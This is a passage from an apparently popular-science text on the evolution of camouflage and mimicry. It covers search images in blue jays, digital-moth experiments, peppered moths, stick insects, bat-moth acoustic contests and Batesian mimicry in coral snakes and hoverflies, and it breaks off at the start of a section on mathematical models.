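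A cluttered background can also make prey harder to find. On smooth bark a moth may be the only irregular object, while rough bark has many patches a bird has to check. Kamil and Bond (2001), in *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology*, describe an experiment in which blue jays searched photographs of moths on trees with more or less complex bark. The jays were less accurate and slower to decide on complex bark. Complex bark also tended to match the moths better, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of clutter from the effect of matching.

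### Learning what to look for

In 1960 Luuk Tinbergen published a study of the insects that small birds ate in pine woods. The birds ate fewer of an insect than expected when it was scarce and more than expected when it was common, and the change was fairly sudden. Tinbergen suggested that after finding the same kind of prey several times in a row, a bird begins to look for its features. Biologists call this temporary focus a search image. But the birds might have moved to the parts of the trees where the common insect lived, or preferred familiar food.

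Alexandra Pietrewicz and Alan Kamil designed an experiment in the 1970s that excluded these explanations. Blue jays in eastern North America hunt underwing moths, which rest on tree trunks by day. Pietrewicz and Kamil showed captive jays slides of tree trunks, half of them with a moth. A jay got a piece of mealworm if it pecked at a moth and had to wait 30 seconds if it pecked at an empty trunk. It could also peck a separate key to move on to the next slide. The jays never ate the moths they found, so a preference for the taste of one species could not affect the results.

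Each jay saw two kinds of sequence, both with eight moths among 16 slides. One kind showed a single moth species, and the other showed two species in random order. The jays got better at finding moths during the single-species sequences but not during the mixed ones.

Alan Bond and Kamil later found that a search image can also hinder a predator. After a run of one type of computer-generated moth, jays were worse at finding a different type, but only if it was harder to see than the first. The psychologist Kate Plaisted had proposed instead that runs help because they leave a bird less time to forget the last moth. In Bond and Kamil's data, however, the time since the last moth of the same type had no effect on whether the jays found the next one.

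### Digital moths whose survivors breed

In nature, predators also change the prey population, which fixed slides can't reproduce. Bond and Kamil therefore had six jays hunt digital moths in a study published in 1998. The population began with 240 moths, 80 of each of three patterns, on a speckled background. The computer removed the moths the jays found and copied the others to bring the population back to 240 for the next day.

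Each of the three types soon settled at its own level, whatever the starting numbers, and the type that was hardest to see was the most common. The researchers reduced the most common type and increased a rarer one several times, and the population returned to the same levels each time. The more common a type became, the more likely the jays were to find it.

This is the frequency-dependent selection that favours rare eggs among hosts and rare parasites among cuckoos. A simplified model with two types shows why it leads to a stable mixture. Suppose that a jay finds a moth of type *i* with a chance of $a_i + b\,p_i$, where $p_i$ is the type's share of the population, $a_i$ is how easily the jay finds the type when it is very rare, and *b* is how much practice helps. The shares stop changing when both types are equally likely to survive. If type 1 has a share of *p*, this happens when $a_1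 + bp = a_2 + b(1-p)$, which gives

$$p^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_2-a_1}{2b}$$

With $a_1$ at 0.3, $a_2$ at 0.4 and *b* at 0.4, type 1 settles at 62.5% of the population. If its share rises above that, jays find it more often than type 2 and its share falls again. But if the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is larger than *b*, practice can't offset it, and type 1 replaces type 2 completely.

Bond and Kamil introduced a new type of moth that was about as hard to see as the others. It multiplied until the jays began to search for it, then fell to about the same level as two of the original types. Another new type was so hard to see that only two of the six jays had learned to find it after 50 generations. It took over the population, and the other types survived only because the researchers restored each to five moths in every generation. Search images therefore preserve variety only among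 types that are about equally hard to see.

### Can jays make moths more varied?

The patterns in the 1998 experiment were fixed, but in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) gave each moth digital genes that determined the patches on its wings and their overall brightness and contrast. Each offspring combined the genes of two parents and had about three random mutations on average.

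Bond and Kamil began with 200 moths that varied only moderately in appearance. They showed each moth once a day to one of four jays. Moths the jays missed were 2.5 times as likely to become parents as the average moth they found, and among the moths they found, those that took longer to find had a slight advantage. The experiment ran for 100 generations, and they repeated it twice from the same starting population.

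Moths might have changed over 100 generations even without jays, so the researchers simulated 200 populations in which parents were chosen at random. They simulated another 200 in which moths that were harder to see had more offspring, using a formula based on the jays' average performance. The formula did not depend on how common a pattern was, so any difference between these populations and the real experiment should be due to frequency-dependent selection.

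| Moths hunted by jays, after 100 generations | Compared with random breeding | Compared with selection that ignored how common a pattern was |
|---|---|---|
| How hard they were to see | Harder in all three runs | Easier in all three runs |
| How varied they were | More varied in two of three runs | More varied in all three runs |

The moths' average score on Bond and Kamil's index of background matching rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and the index of variety nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.53. The moths hunted by jays were easier to see than those in the second set of simulations, probably because a fairly visible moth can survive if it looks unlike the ones the jays are searching for.

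The jays' mistakes support this explanation. They were correct on 92% of trials with the most visible moths, 89% with intermediate ones and 76% with the hardest. They were more likely to miss one of the hardest moths if it looked unlike the last moth they had found. This resemblance made no difference for the more visible moths.

The evidence that jays increased variety beyond what mutation alone would produce is weaker than the evidence that they made moths harder to see. Only two of the three runs ended up more varied than the randomly breeding moths. In both, variety rose abruptly, apparently when mutations that changed a whole wing's brightness or contrast spread through the population, so the result may depend on how the digital genes worked. There is stronger evidence that jays preserved more variety than selection for concealment alone would have.

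It is less clear whether the moths or the jays were ahead. The moths became harder to see, but the jays' accuracy hardly changed during each run and rose from one run to the next. The jays searched more cautiously when moths in general were hard to find, and they had months of practice. Their accuracy also rose and fell about every ten generations, as in the earlier experiment, where it changed as particular types of moth became more or less common. The jays therefore kept up by learning. It is uncertain whether wild birds would do as well, because these four had to search only a small screen and a moth was present in half the trials.

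### Are some kinds of camouflage harder to learn?

A pattern that hides an animal from an inexperienced predator could still be easy to learn to spot. Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013), in *Defeating Crypsis*, tested this by asking 420 people to find triangular "moths" on pictures of oak bark on a touchscreen. High-contrast disruptive targets were the hardest to find in every experiment that included them. But when four kinds of target appeared on the screen together, people improved faster at finding high-contrast targets than low-contrast ones, whether or not the markings broke up the outline. The advantage of a bold pattern might therefore shrink as a predator gains experience. The researchers found no difference in learning speed when each person saw only one kind of target, or five kinds one after another.

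The 2018 experiment by Troscianko and colleagues tested search images more closely. Each of 360 people first searched for 32 targets of two kinds in mixed order. Some then had a run of 16 targets of one kind, while others continued with the mixture. People generally got faster in the second stage, even with the mixture, so some of the improvement came from practice. Those who had a run of disruptive targets, whose patterns break up their outline, didn't improve, and in one comparison they became slower (*P* = 0.011). People seem to learn little that helps them find such targets.

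People who had been searching for targets with a bright spot were also slower to find disruptive targets than people who had seen only disruptive ones (*P* = 0.027). This was the only significant result among many comparisons of that type, so it could be due to chance. Disruptive patterns were hard to find in both studies, but the results differ on whether they are hard to learn. The difference may come from contrast, which varied in the 2013 experiments and can give searchers something to look for.

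All these targets were artificial, but *Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation* (Troscianko, Nokelainen and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of real shore crabs on natural backgrounds. Shore crabs vary greatly even within one habitat, and may be green, black, pale, spotted, mottled or disruptively patterned. People searched for the crabs in an online game, making 40,354 captures over 1,751 plays. Players found the same crab faster each time they met it. When the game switched to a new crab of the same general type, they took 13% longer than for the previous crab, and when it switched to a different type they took 28% longer.

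Switching was not always harder when the two types looked less alike. Pale and disruptive crabs were hard to switch to whatever the player had seen before, while green and black ones were easy. So a crab may benefit from being intrinsically hard to search for as well as from being rare. The delays were only a few hundred milliseconds, but the researchers argue that a bird that doesn't notice a crab in its first glance or two will usually move on. The players were people, though, and unlike gulls, they saw exactly the same crab several times in a row.

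### Peppered moths and a changing background

The peppered moth is the classic example of camouflage evolving in the wild. Most of these moths in Britain were pale and speckled until the nineteenth century, when soot darkened tree trunks and killed the lichen on them. A dark form then almost replaced the pale one in industrial areas. The dark form declined after clean-air laws in the 1950s, and in parts of north-west England it fell from over 90% of the moths around 1960 to under 10% in the early 2000s.

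Biologists had long attributed both changes to birds, and Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, tested the camouflage part of this explanation. They calculated how the moths look to a bird and found that the pale form matches lichen more closely than the dark form does. In unpolluted woodland, pale artificial moths survived 21% better than dark ones. Michael Majerus released 4,864 live moths near Cambridge between 2001 and 2007, and birds took a larger share of the dark ones.

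A 21% difference is enough to produce a change of the observed size. If it applied once per generation, the dark form would fall from 90% to 10% of the population in about 30 generations, given that a single copy of the gene variant makes a peppered moth dark. That is about 30 years, since the moths have one generation a year. The decline in north-west England took about 40 years, but the trees became clean gradually.

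This is strong evidence that birds select for camouflage, but it isn't evidence of an arms race. The moths evolved because the bark changed, and the birds need not have become any better at finding them. The pale form also didn't need to be rare to have an advantage on clean trees.

### Stick insects over thirty years

*Timema cristinae*, a wingless Californian stick insect, offers a better test of whether rarity protects prey in the wild. It feeds mainly on two shrubs. A plain green form is well hidden on the broad leaves of *Ceanothus*, and a green form with a white stripe down its back on the needle-like leaves of *Adenostoma*. Birds and lizards hunt both forms, and most populations contain both.

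Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, compiled counts from 1990 to 2023 and concentrated on ten populations with an average of 14 years of data each. In all ten, when the striped form became more common one year, it tended to become rarer the next. The insects breed once a year, so these are changes between generations.

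They measured the strength of this pattern with the slope *D*, from the relationship

$$\Delta p = D\,(p-\hat p)$$

where *p* is the share of striped insects, $\Delta p$ is its change by the next year, and $\hat p$ is the share at which it would stop changing. *D* was negative in every population and averaged −0.48. If striped insects were 10 percentage points above their equilibrium, they would therefore be about 5 points above it a year later.

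Sampling error also produces a negative slope, so the slope alone is not sufficient evidence of frequency-dependent selection. If researchers by chance catch too high a proportion of striped insects one year, the next year's figure will usually be lower. The full data set has 48,349 insects in 692 estimates, or about 70 per estimate. At that sample size, an estimate near 70% would typically be off by five or six percentage points.

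Nosil and colleagues also did an experiment that avoids this problem. They put striped and green insects on *Adenostoma* bushes, varying the striped share from 5% to 95% across bushes in steps of five points, and later counted how many of each form they recaptured. The striped form survived better than the green one when it was rare, and its relative advantage declined steadily as it became more common. From these results, they predicted a balance at 75% striped, close to the average of 70% in natural populations on that shrub. They think birds cause this by switching search images to the more common form. That is likely, given the experiments with jays, but Nosil's team measured the insects' survival and not the birds' behaviour.

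The fluctuations are harder to explain. If nothing else were acting, a *D* of −0.48 would roughly halve any departure from equilibrium each year, yet the year-to-year changes did not shrink over time. Chance variation in small populations can keep disturbing the balance, but the observed changes were 1.3 to 2.7 times larger than those in the researchers' simulations of chance and frequency-dependent selection. Something else must push the populations away from equilibrium, perhaps weather, changes in the local predators or insects moving between nearby bushes.

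The stick insects evolve every year, but they have not become steadily better hidden over three decades. They can also only evolve patterns for which the necessary mutations have occurred. A related species, *Timema podura*, is dark rather than striped on *Adenostoma*. When the researchers released dark and striped *T. cristinae* on that shrub, more of the striped ones survived. *T. podura* lacks at least one of the large DNA rearrangements linked to the stripe, which may have left it with a poorer disguise, though it also lives in a different habitat, where dark colouring may work better.

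### Hide or advertise?

Some insects display bright colours that predators associate with a bad taste or a sting. Unlike camouflaged prey, they are in more danger when rare, because predators must first learn what the colours mean. Thompson and Portugal (2025) describe an experiment in which wild-caught birds attacked a larger share of distasteful, warning-coloured prey when it was rare. In another, great tits hunted wood tiger moths, and the white and red forms were safer when common, but the yellow form was not.

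A hidden insect should therefore do best where few others hide in the same way, and a brightly coloured one where many others carry the same signal. In *Global selection on insect antipredator coloration* (2025), Medina, Exnerová and colleagues tested how such conditions affect survival by putting out 15,018 paper "moths" at 21 sites on six continents and recording attacks by local predators. *Warning colour or camouflage*, from the Max Planck Institute for Chemical Ecology, describes the three designs used: dull brown camouflage, the widespread orange-and-black warning pattern, and an unusual blue-and-black one.

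Whether camouflage or warning colours protected prey better depended on the environment. Camouflage did better where other camouflaged prey were rare and light was low, and warning colours did better where predators attacked less often. Competition among predators was the most important influence, according to GBIF's *Predator competition and environmental context shape antipredator colour strategies*. Heavy competition led to more early attacks on warning-coloured prey and slowed the predators' learning, presumably because hungry birds are more willing to risk eating distasteful prey. An unusual blue-and-black pattern did worse where typical warning colours were common.

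The result for camouflage fits the idea that predators that often meet hidden prey become good at finding it. It extends the advantage of rarity from the forms of one species to whole communities of species. But the evidence compares places, so the relevant sample size is 21 sites, not 15,018 targets. Sites with many camouflaged insects may also attract birds that specialise in finding them, or differ in some other way. GBIF suggests that camouflage may be less stable than warning coloration over evolutionary time. That is a reasonable guess, but an experiment with paper moths can't confirm it because they never reproduce.

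### When searching gives the hunter away

A moth can't tell that a jay is looking for it, because looking gives off no signal. But most bats that hunt in the dark must call and listen for the echoes, and many moths have ears that detect those calls. These ears typically have only a few sensory cells. A moth usually turns away from faint calls and dives or loops unpredictably when the calls are loud.

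The moth has an advantage in distance, because a call reaches it after one journey, while the bat has to hear an echo that has travelled both ways. Sound pressure falls in proportion to distance on each journey. If *A* is the loudness of the call at the bat's mouth, the greatest distances at which the moth hears the bat and the bat detects the moth are roughly

$$R_{\text{moth}} \propto A, \qquad R_{\text{bat}} \propto \sqrt{A}$$

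A bat that calls more quietly therefore shortens the moth's warning distance much more than its own detection distance. Suppose, for illustration, that a moth hears a loud bat at 30 m and that this bat can detect the moth at 10 m. (Air also absorbs high-pitched sound, which this calculation ignores.)

| Loudness of the call | Moth hears the bat at | Bat detects the moth at |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 m | 10 m |
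| One-tenth | 3 m | 3.2 m |
| One-hundredth | 0.3 m | 1 m |

The barbastelle, a European bat that catches insects in flight, seems to avoid alerting moths by calling quietly. Goerlitz and colleagues reported in 2010 that its calls are 10 to 100 times quieter than those of other bats that hunt in the same way. They tracked flying bats to calculate the loudness of their calls, recorded nerve signals from moths' ears and identified the bats' prey from DNA in their droppings. Moths did not detect the barbastelle until it was very close, and it ate mainly moths with ears.

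Moths can't easily counter this by reacting to fainter sounds. A quiet bat 3 m away can sound as faint as a loud one at 30 m, which is too far to have detected the moth. A moth that fled from every faint call would spend much of the night escaping from bats that posed no threat. The barbastelle therefore probably benefits from being unusual, as a rare cuckoo does.

The barbastelle has an advantage over eared moths in a single encounter, but its quiet calls let it search less air. In the example, a bat that calls at one-tenth of full loudness detects moths in only about 3% of the volume that a loud bat can cover. Loud bats can also live on the many insects without ears, so the barbastelle's success gives them little reason to become quiet.

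Some moths interfere with the bat's hearing instead. Many tiger moths answer an approaching bat with rapid ultrasonic clicks, which could startle the bat, warn it that the moth is toxic, or disrupt its sonar. Corcoran, Barber and Conner tested these explanations in 2009 by filming big brown bats attacking *Bertholdia trigona*, a tiger moth that bats find edible. If the clicks only startled the bats, the bats should get used to them, and if the clicks were a false warning, the bats should learn to ignore them. Unlike the jays, which got better at finding camouflaged moths with practice, the bats still had trouble catching clicking moths over repeated nights, though they readily caught moths that could not click. The researchers concluded that the clicks jam sonar.

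Moths without ears cannot hear bats coming, but some return a weaker echo, a form of acoustic camouflage that, unlike the clicks, does not reveal the moth. Neil and colleagues reported in 2020 that the furry scales on the thorax of some earless moths absorb an average of 67% of the energy in ultrasound, while those of day-flying butterflies absorb very little. The thin scales on moth wings also absorb ultrasound. Since the energy of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a moth whose whole body absorbed 67% would be detectable at about 76% of the usual distance ($0.33^{1/4}$), and the volume of air in which a bat could find it would shrink by more than half.

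Not all of these traits began as part of an arms race. Kawahara and colleagues estimated in 2019 that several groups of moths had ears well before bats existed, so those ears must first have served another purpose. Quiet bat calls may also have an earlier origin, since bats that pick insects off leaves call softly too. Jamming is easier to explain as a response to bats, because the moths' clicks interfere with echolocation.

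## How accurate must a harmless animal's imitation of a dangerous one be?

A harmless fly with a wasp's yellow and black bands is easy to notice, unlike a camouflaged moth, but it survives when a bird decides to leave it alone. Biologists call the fly's resemblance to a wasp Batesian mimicry, after the British naturalist Henry Bates, who proposed in 1862 that predators avoid some harmless species because they look like harmful ones.

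Because a sting is worse than a missed meal, a bird that is unsure often does best to leave the insect alone, so even a rough copy may be safe. Many mimics are rough copies. Some species of hoverfly, a family of harmless flies, look almost exactly like wasps, while others only slightly resemble them. This is puzzling because researchers have repeatedly found that predators attack poor mimics more often than good ones (Pike and Burman, 2023, *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*), so selection should keep improving the poor ones.

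### When is a rough copy good enough?

The threshold calculation for hosts that reject eggs also works for predators. Suppose a share *m* of the banded insects a bird meets are harmless mimics and the rest are stinging originals. Eating a mimic benefits the bird by *b*, and attacking an original harms it by *c*. If the bird can't tell them apart, attacking is worthwhile only when $m\,b > (1-m)\,c$. If a sting does ten times as much harm as eating a mimic does good, mimics must make up more than about 91% of the banded insects for attacking to be worthwhile.

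Usually the bird can tell them apart to some extent. It should then attack any insect that looks different enough from a typical wasp. The formula for a host's best threshold gives the cut-off, with wasps in place of the host's own eggs and mimics in place of foreign ones:

$$t^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-m)\,c}{m\,b}$$

The table gives the share of mimics that a bird with this threshold would spare. As before, *d* measures how different the two kinds look, and is 1 for a good mimic and 2 for a poor one.

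| Mimics' share of banded insects | Sting costs 10 meals: good mimics spared | Sting costs 10 meals: poor mimics spared | Sting costs 100 meals: good mimics spared | Sting costs 100 meals: poor mimics spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 80% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% | 56% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 90% | 35% | 17% | 97% | 58% |

Mimics lose protection as they become more common, just as cuckoos do. Accuracy also matters less when the imitated animal is more harmful. When half of the banded insects are mimics, a bird spares poor mimics 40 percentage points less often than good ones if a sting harms it as much as missing ten meals, but only about 10 points less often if a sting is as bad as missing a hundred.

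Pike and Burman tested how the risk of harm affects a predator's choices by having 30 people play the predator in a computer game. The players saw rectangles of blue and yellow pixels, one at a time, and chose whether to attack. Originals were about half blue, while mimics ranged from mostly yellow to mostly blue. Players earned a point for attacking a mimic and lost one for attacking an original, which also set off a wristband that gave some players a mild electric shock and others a vibration. Players who risked a shock spared mimics that looked less like the original than those the other players spared (*P* = 0.016), and they took longer to attack close copies.

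Earlier tests on other animals gave mixed results. When great tits hunted artificial prey, more bitter originals protected their mimics slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Pike and Burman suggest that a bitter taste may not be harmful enough to change a bird's behaviour much. A comparison of salamanders found no link between how toxic the originals were and how closely the mimics resembled them.

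Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2013), in *From Cues to Signals*, studied the same question with predators and prey that were self-copying computer programs. A predator that ate a poisonous prey lost a fixed share of its stored food. Predators almost always evolved to avoid poisonous prey if this share was at least 10%, and harmless prey clearly favoured looking poisonous only when the share was that high. In a further test, the disguise worked only a quarter of the time. Compared with when it always worked, fewer prey adopted it if the poison took 10% to 40% of the predator's food, but more did if the poison took 75% or all of it. Disguise can therefore be worthwhile even if it usually fails, provided the original is dangerous enough. However, these prey switched from one label to another, so the experiment can't show how a likeness improves by small steps.

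### Coral snakes and clay snakes

The best field evidence comes from snakes. The eastern coral snake of the south-eastern United States has red, yellow and black rings and venom that can kill most predators. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has similar rings in a slightly different order, and its range extends much farther north. If the rings protect kingsnakes because predators avoid coral snakes, the protection should disappear where there are no coral snakes.

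Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig, in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, tested this with replicas made of modelling clay, which keeps the tooth marks of any animal that bites it. According to UT Austin's *snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), they put about 1,200 replicas at 40 sites, 16 in the Carolinas and 24 in Arizona, where a different kingsnake mimics the western coral snake. Coral snakes lived at 22 of the sites.

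At each spot the researchers tied down three replicas: one ringed, one plain brown, and one with the ringed replica's bright colours in lengthwise stripes. They included the striped one to test whether predators avoid bright colours in any pattern. About a month later, a team member who didn't know where each replica had been placed checked it for tooth marks. If predators ignored the pattern, about a third of the attacks should have been on ringed replicas.

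Ringed replicas in Arizona received about 13% of attacks where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they didn't, according to Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine. Published figures for the Carolinas vary, but the contrast is large whichever is used. Endeavors gives 65% for North Carolina sites without coral snakes, while David Pfennig, quoted by Wong in *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, gives about 50%, compared with about 6% where coral snakes lived.

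The figures of 50% and 65% are well above a third, so predators outside the coral snake's range attacked the ringed replicas more than the others, perhaps because bright rings are easy to see. A mimic with no coral snakes nearby may therefore be worse off than a plain snake.

Predators probably don't learn to avoid coral snakes by trial and error, because the first mistake may kill them. Other researchers have found that some predators avoid the pattern from birth. But inborn differences may not be the whole explanation in Arizona, where sites with and without coral snakes on one mountain were at most about three miles apart. A coyote or a bear can easily travel that far, so some predators may also learn locally.

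### Are the best mimics where the original is rare?

By the threshold calculation, predators should tolerate poor copies more where originals are common. Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, compared Florida, where coral snakes are common, with North Carolina, the northern edge of their range. Museum records and published counts gave an average of 2.6 coral snakes per kingsnake in Florida's counties and 0.4 in North Carolina's. They measured the proportions of red and black on each snake's back. North Carolina's kingsnakes matched the local coral snakes, but Florida's differed significantly from them and varied more.

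The researchers then put out three kinds of clay snake: a good mimic, a poor one with more red and less black, and a plain brown one. In North Carolina, the good mimics received an average of 12.5% of attacks, significantly less than a third (*P* = 0.039), and the poor ones 41%. In Florida, predators attacked good and poor mimics equally often, but they attacked only nine replicas in total. The published averages for Florida imply that none of the nine was brown, the opposite of what we would expect if rings deterred predators there.

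Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009), in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, used 748 replica snakes, of which predators attacked 104. Some looked like a camouflaged, blotched milksnake, some like a scarlet kingsnake, and some were halfway between. The kingsnake's ancestors were probably camouflaged, and it is hard to see how its rings could have evolved gradually, because a snake partway to mimicry is neither well hidden nor a convincing coral snake. In North Carolina, predators attacked the halfway snakes more than the other two kinds (*P* = 0.05). In Florida, where coral snakes are common, they did not (*P* > 0.9), which suggests that mimicry could evolve in small steps in such places.

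This doesn't establish that the two states differ, because one borderline result and one null result can easily arise by chance from the same underlying pattern. If the two estimates are about equally precise, the difference between them has a *P* value of about 0.17. The evidence from real snakes is stronger than that from clay ones, since Florida's kingsnakes are less accurate mimics. On a larger scale, Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, combined the ranges, colours and ancestry of all snake species in the Americas and found that coral snakes predict where harmless snakes evolved similar colours.

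### What happens when the original disappears?

The coral snake once lived in the North Carolina Sandhills, an area of sandy pine savannah, but it was always rare there and nobody has collected one since 1960. Akcali and Pfennig (2014), in *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction*, compared 27 Sandhills kingsnakes, collected between the 1970s and the 2010s, with the five local coral snakes in museums. The kingsnakes became more like coral snakes over time (*P* = 0.014), although the likeness might have been expected to fade without coral snakes to keep predators wary. The year of collection explained 22% of the variation. Neither Florida kingsnakes nor Sandhills corn snakes, which have red and black blotches and don't mimic coral snakes, showed a significant trend.

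Akcali and Pfennig call this "evolutionary momentum". A predator that mistook a coral snake for a kingsnake could die, while one that made the opposite mistake lost only a meal. Predators therefore evolved a strong aversion to the coral snake's pattern, and too few generations have passed for it to disappear. Because coral snakes were rare even before 1960, only accurate copies benefited from this aversion, and they still do. This is a case of evolutionary lag in the receiver, the predator, and Akcali and Pfennig expect the mimicry to break down eventually, as it has farther north.

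The reed warblers at Wicken Fen became less wary much faster, probably because they learn much of this caution from neighbours, whereas an inborn aversion can fade only over generations.

The Sandhills evidence is suggestive but limited. Akcali and Pfennig had too few kingsnakes from before 1960 to tell whether the change began earlier, as coral snakes were dying out. The Florida comparison is also weak, since only three of its 23 kingsnakes date from the 1980s and 1990s. Mimicry can change fast, however. *Rapid evolution of a Batesian mimicry trait in a butterfly* reports that the wing pattern of an Asian swallowtail evolved rapidly after a new species for it to mimic arrived.

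### Why are so many hoverflies poor mimics?

The threshold calculation suggests that some mimicry is poor because predators may gain little from telling mimic and original apart. A copy that looks poor to a person may also look perfect to a predator with different eyes. A third explanation, which Gilbert (2005) favoured after reviewing the theories for hoverflies, is that an insect that looks a little like several stinging species may get some protection from each.

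Penney, Hassall and colleagues (2012), in *A comparative analysis of the evolution of imperfect mimicry*, tested several explanations for imperfect mimicry by comparing hoverfly species. They found that larger hoverflies are more accurate mimics, even after accounting for the species' shared ancestry. They concluded that rough mimicry is enough for small hoverflies because selection on them is weak. A small fly is a small meal, so a bird gains little by risking a sting for it. In the formula, making the meal ten times smaller has the same effect as making the sting ten times worse. If half of the banded insects are mimics, either change raises the share of poor mimics that a bird spares from 56% to 90%.

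The comparison also counted against an explanation from kin selection, according to the blog post *Merodon equestris, the Narcissus fly, a bumblebee mimic* (2012). If mimics are numerous and very accurate, predators may start attacking everything with bands, including the mimics' relatives, so accuracy should be lower in abundant species. But the poor mimics were no more abundant than the good ones. According to the post, the researchers did not explicitly test whether ancestry limits how accurate a species can become. The likeness scores also came from human raters, and larger flies may differ in other ways, such as which predators hunt them, so body size is good but indirect evidence for weak selection.

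### Testing insects that don't exist

Comparisons between living species can't show how well an insect would do if it were slightly more like a wasp than any real fly. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made models of such insects for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed real flies and wasps from many angles, built digital versions, and calculated shapes, colours, patterns and sizes 25%, 50% or 75% of the way from fly to common wasp. They then 3D-printed the results in full colour, using three kinds of fly as starting points: a non-mimic, a moderately good mimic and a very good one.

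Wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge learned to open small dishes with an insect printed on the lid. Dishes with flies held a mealworm and those with wasps were empty. By the end of three weeks' training, 88% of the first dishes the birds opened at each feeder showed flies. The researchers then added dishes with pictures intermediate between a fly and a wasp, all of which held a mealworm. After about ten days, the birds were opening the wasp dishes significantly later than any others, including those with a picture that was 75% wasp. They opened the 75% mimics later than the less accurate ones.

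Greater accuracy therefore gave more protection across the whole range, at least against great tits that had time to practise. But a great tit that opened an empty dish lost only a moment, so it had little reason to avoid even fairly good copies, whereas a bird that attacks a real wasp risks a sting. The birds could also compare the insects side by side, which they can rarely do in nature. The experiment is strong evidence that birds can see the faults in poor mimics, but they might still avoid a 50% wasp in the wild.

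A second experiment tested whether a mimic benefits from resembling several originals. At some feeders only the common wasp marked an empty dish, and at others a black and yellow solitary wasp did too. If mimics do benefit, one halfway between the two wasps should be safer than one that differs as much from the nearer wasp but doesn't resemble the other. Taylor and colleagues found no such advantage in 5,987 presentations. This is evidence against Gilbert's favoured explanation where the same birds meet both wasps, but a halfway mimic might still benefit if some predators know one wasp and some know the other. Adding a second wasp did reduce the differences in protection between mimics, because more designs were close to one wasp or the other.

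To find out which features matter, the researchers trained newly hatched chickens to expect food from a fly but not a wasp. They then showed them 31 combinations in which shape, colour, pattern and size varied separately. The chicks attacked everything but hesitated longer before a wasp (median 1.28 seconds) than before a fly (0.86 seconds). Colour had the clearest effect on hesitation. Size came next, although the wasp and the fly differed by only 2 mm, and shape and pattern mattered less. Selection by birds may therefore perfect a fly's colours while leaving its shape and pattern rough.

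Invertebrates also eat hoverflies, and Taylor and colleagues tested three kinds of invertebrate predator by pairing the printed wasp with an unpleasant experience. The table compares these predators with the great tits.

| Predator | How wasp-like a mimic had to be to get about as much protection as the wasp |
|---|---|
| Great tits | More than 75% |
| Jumping spiders | 75% |
| Praying mantises | 50% |
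| Crab spiders | 50%, though the trend was less clear |

The experiment had only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders, so it could have missed small differences between the better mimics and the wasp. But the gap between mantises and great tits is large and fits what biologists know of their eyesight, since mantises see colour poorly. The tests also differed in the consequences of a mistake for the predator, so eyesight alone does not explain the gap. Mimicry in a fly hunted mostly by mantises could stop improving much earlier than in one hunted by birds.

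These results suggest that predators' limits and weak selection explain poor mimicry better than resemblance to several originals does. The first two can also work together, since a bird that can see a flaw in the imitation may still have no reason to act on it.

### Why can't the original escape?

Some hosts of brood parasites, such as drongos and prinias, have evolved eggs that are harder to copy. We might expect wasps and coral snakes to evolve warning patterns that are harder to copy, because mimics harm them too. A predator that eats a few harmless ringed snakes may become more willing to attack the next one, which could be a coral snake.

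Mikaberidze and Haque (2008), in *Survival benefits in mimicry*, modelled this effect. In their equations, each attack shifts a predator's chance of attacking that kind of prey towards a fixed value, which is low for defended prey and high for harmless prey. Suppose predators that know an original well attack it 10% of the time and a harmless mimic 70% of the time. If they can't tell the two apart and never forget, they will eventually attack both at a rate of

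$$0.1\,(1-m) + 0.7\,m$$

where *m* is again the mimics' share. When the two are equally common, the rate is 40%, so the mimic has made attacks on the original four times as likely.

An original that looked different would escape its mimics, but predators would not yet have learned to avoid it. In this model, predators attack an unfamiliar pattern 50% of the time, so the original gains immediately only if the rate above exceeds 50%, which requires mimics to make up more than two-thirds of the lookalikes. If many originals changed together, predators would soon learn the new pattern, but selection acts on individuals, and the first to change would be rare. The experiments with distasteful prey showed that rare warning colours can be dangerous to their owner.

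If a host such as a drongo lays unusual eggs, she can learn to recognise them in her own nest without any other animal having to learn anything.

| | Cuckoo's egg | Harmless mimic of a dangerous animal |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the original? | The host | A third species |
| Who judges the copy? | The host | A predator |
| What does the judge lose by accepting a fake? | Usually the whole brood | One meal |
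| What does the judge lose by rejecting an original? | Some of its own eggs | Health or life |
| Who must learn if the original changes? | The host alone | Every predator that meets it |

A cuckoo's host loses by being copied, decides which eggs to reject and lays the original eggs, so selection can improve its eyesight and its eggs together. In Batesian mimicry, the species being copied also loses, but it doesn't control what predators attack. Predators decide that, but they gain only a meal by recognizing a mimic, so selection on them to do so is weak when the species being copied is dangerous.

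This argument is mostly theoretical, but coral snakes provide a small test. If mimics drove the species they resemble to change, coral snakes in North Carolina, where kingsnakes outnumber them and closely resemble them, should look different from those in Florida. Harper and Pfennig compared 22 coral snakes from North Carolina with 25 from Florida and found no significant difference in how much red or black they had. Interbreeding between the populations could have kept them alike, and coral snakes might have changed in ways that nobody measured.

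## Over many generations, does either side win?

Coral snakes look much the same whether or not close mimics outnumber them, but prinia eggs have changed within decades. Biologists use mathematical models to work out when a copied species should evolve away from its mimic, when the two should reach a stable state, and which side should stay ahead. Most of these models assume one of two kinds of contest.

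### Two kinds of contest

In a matching contest, deception works if the mimic is close enough to the original. Let *x* be a trait of the mimic, such as how dark its egg is, and *y* the same trait in the original. The chance that the deception succeeds is

$$q = e^{-(x-y)^2/2w^2}$$

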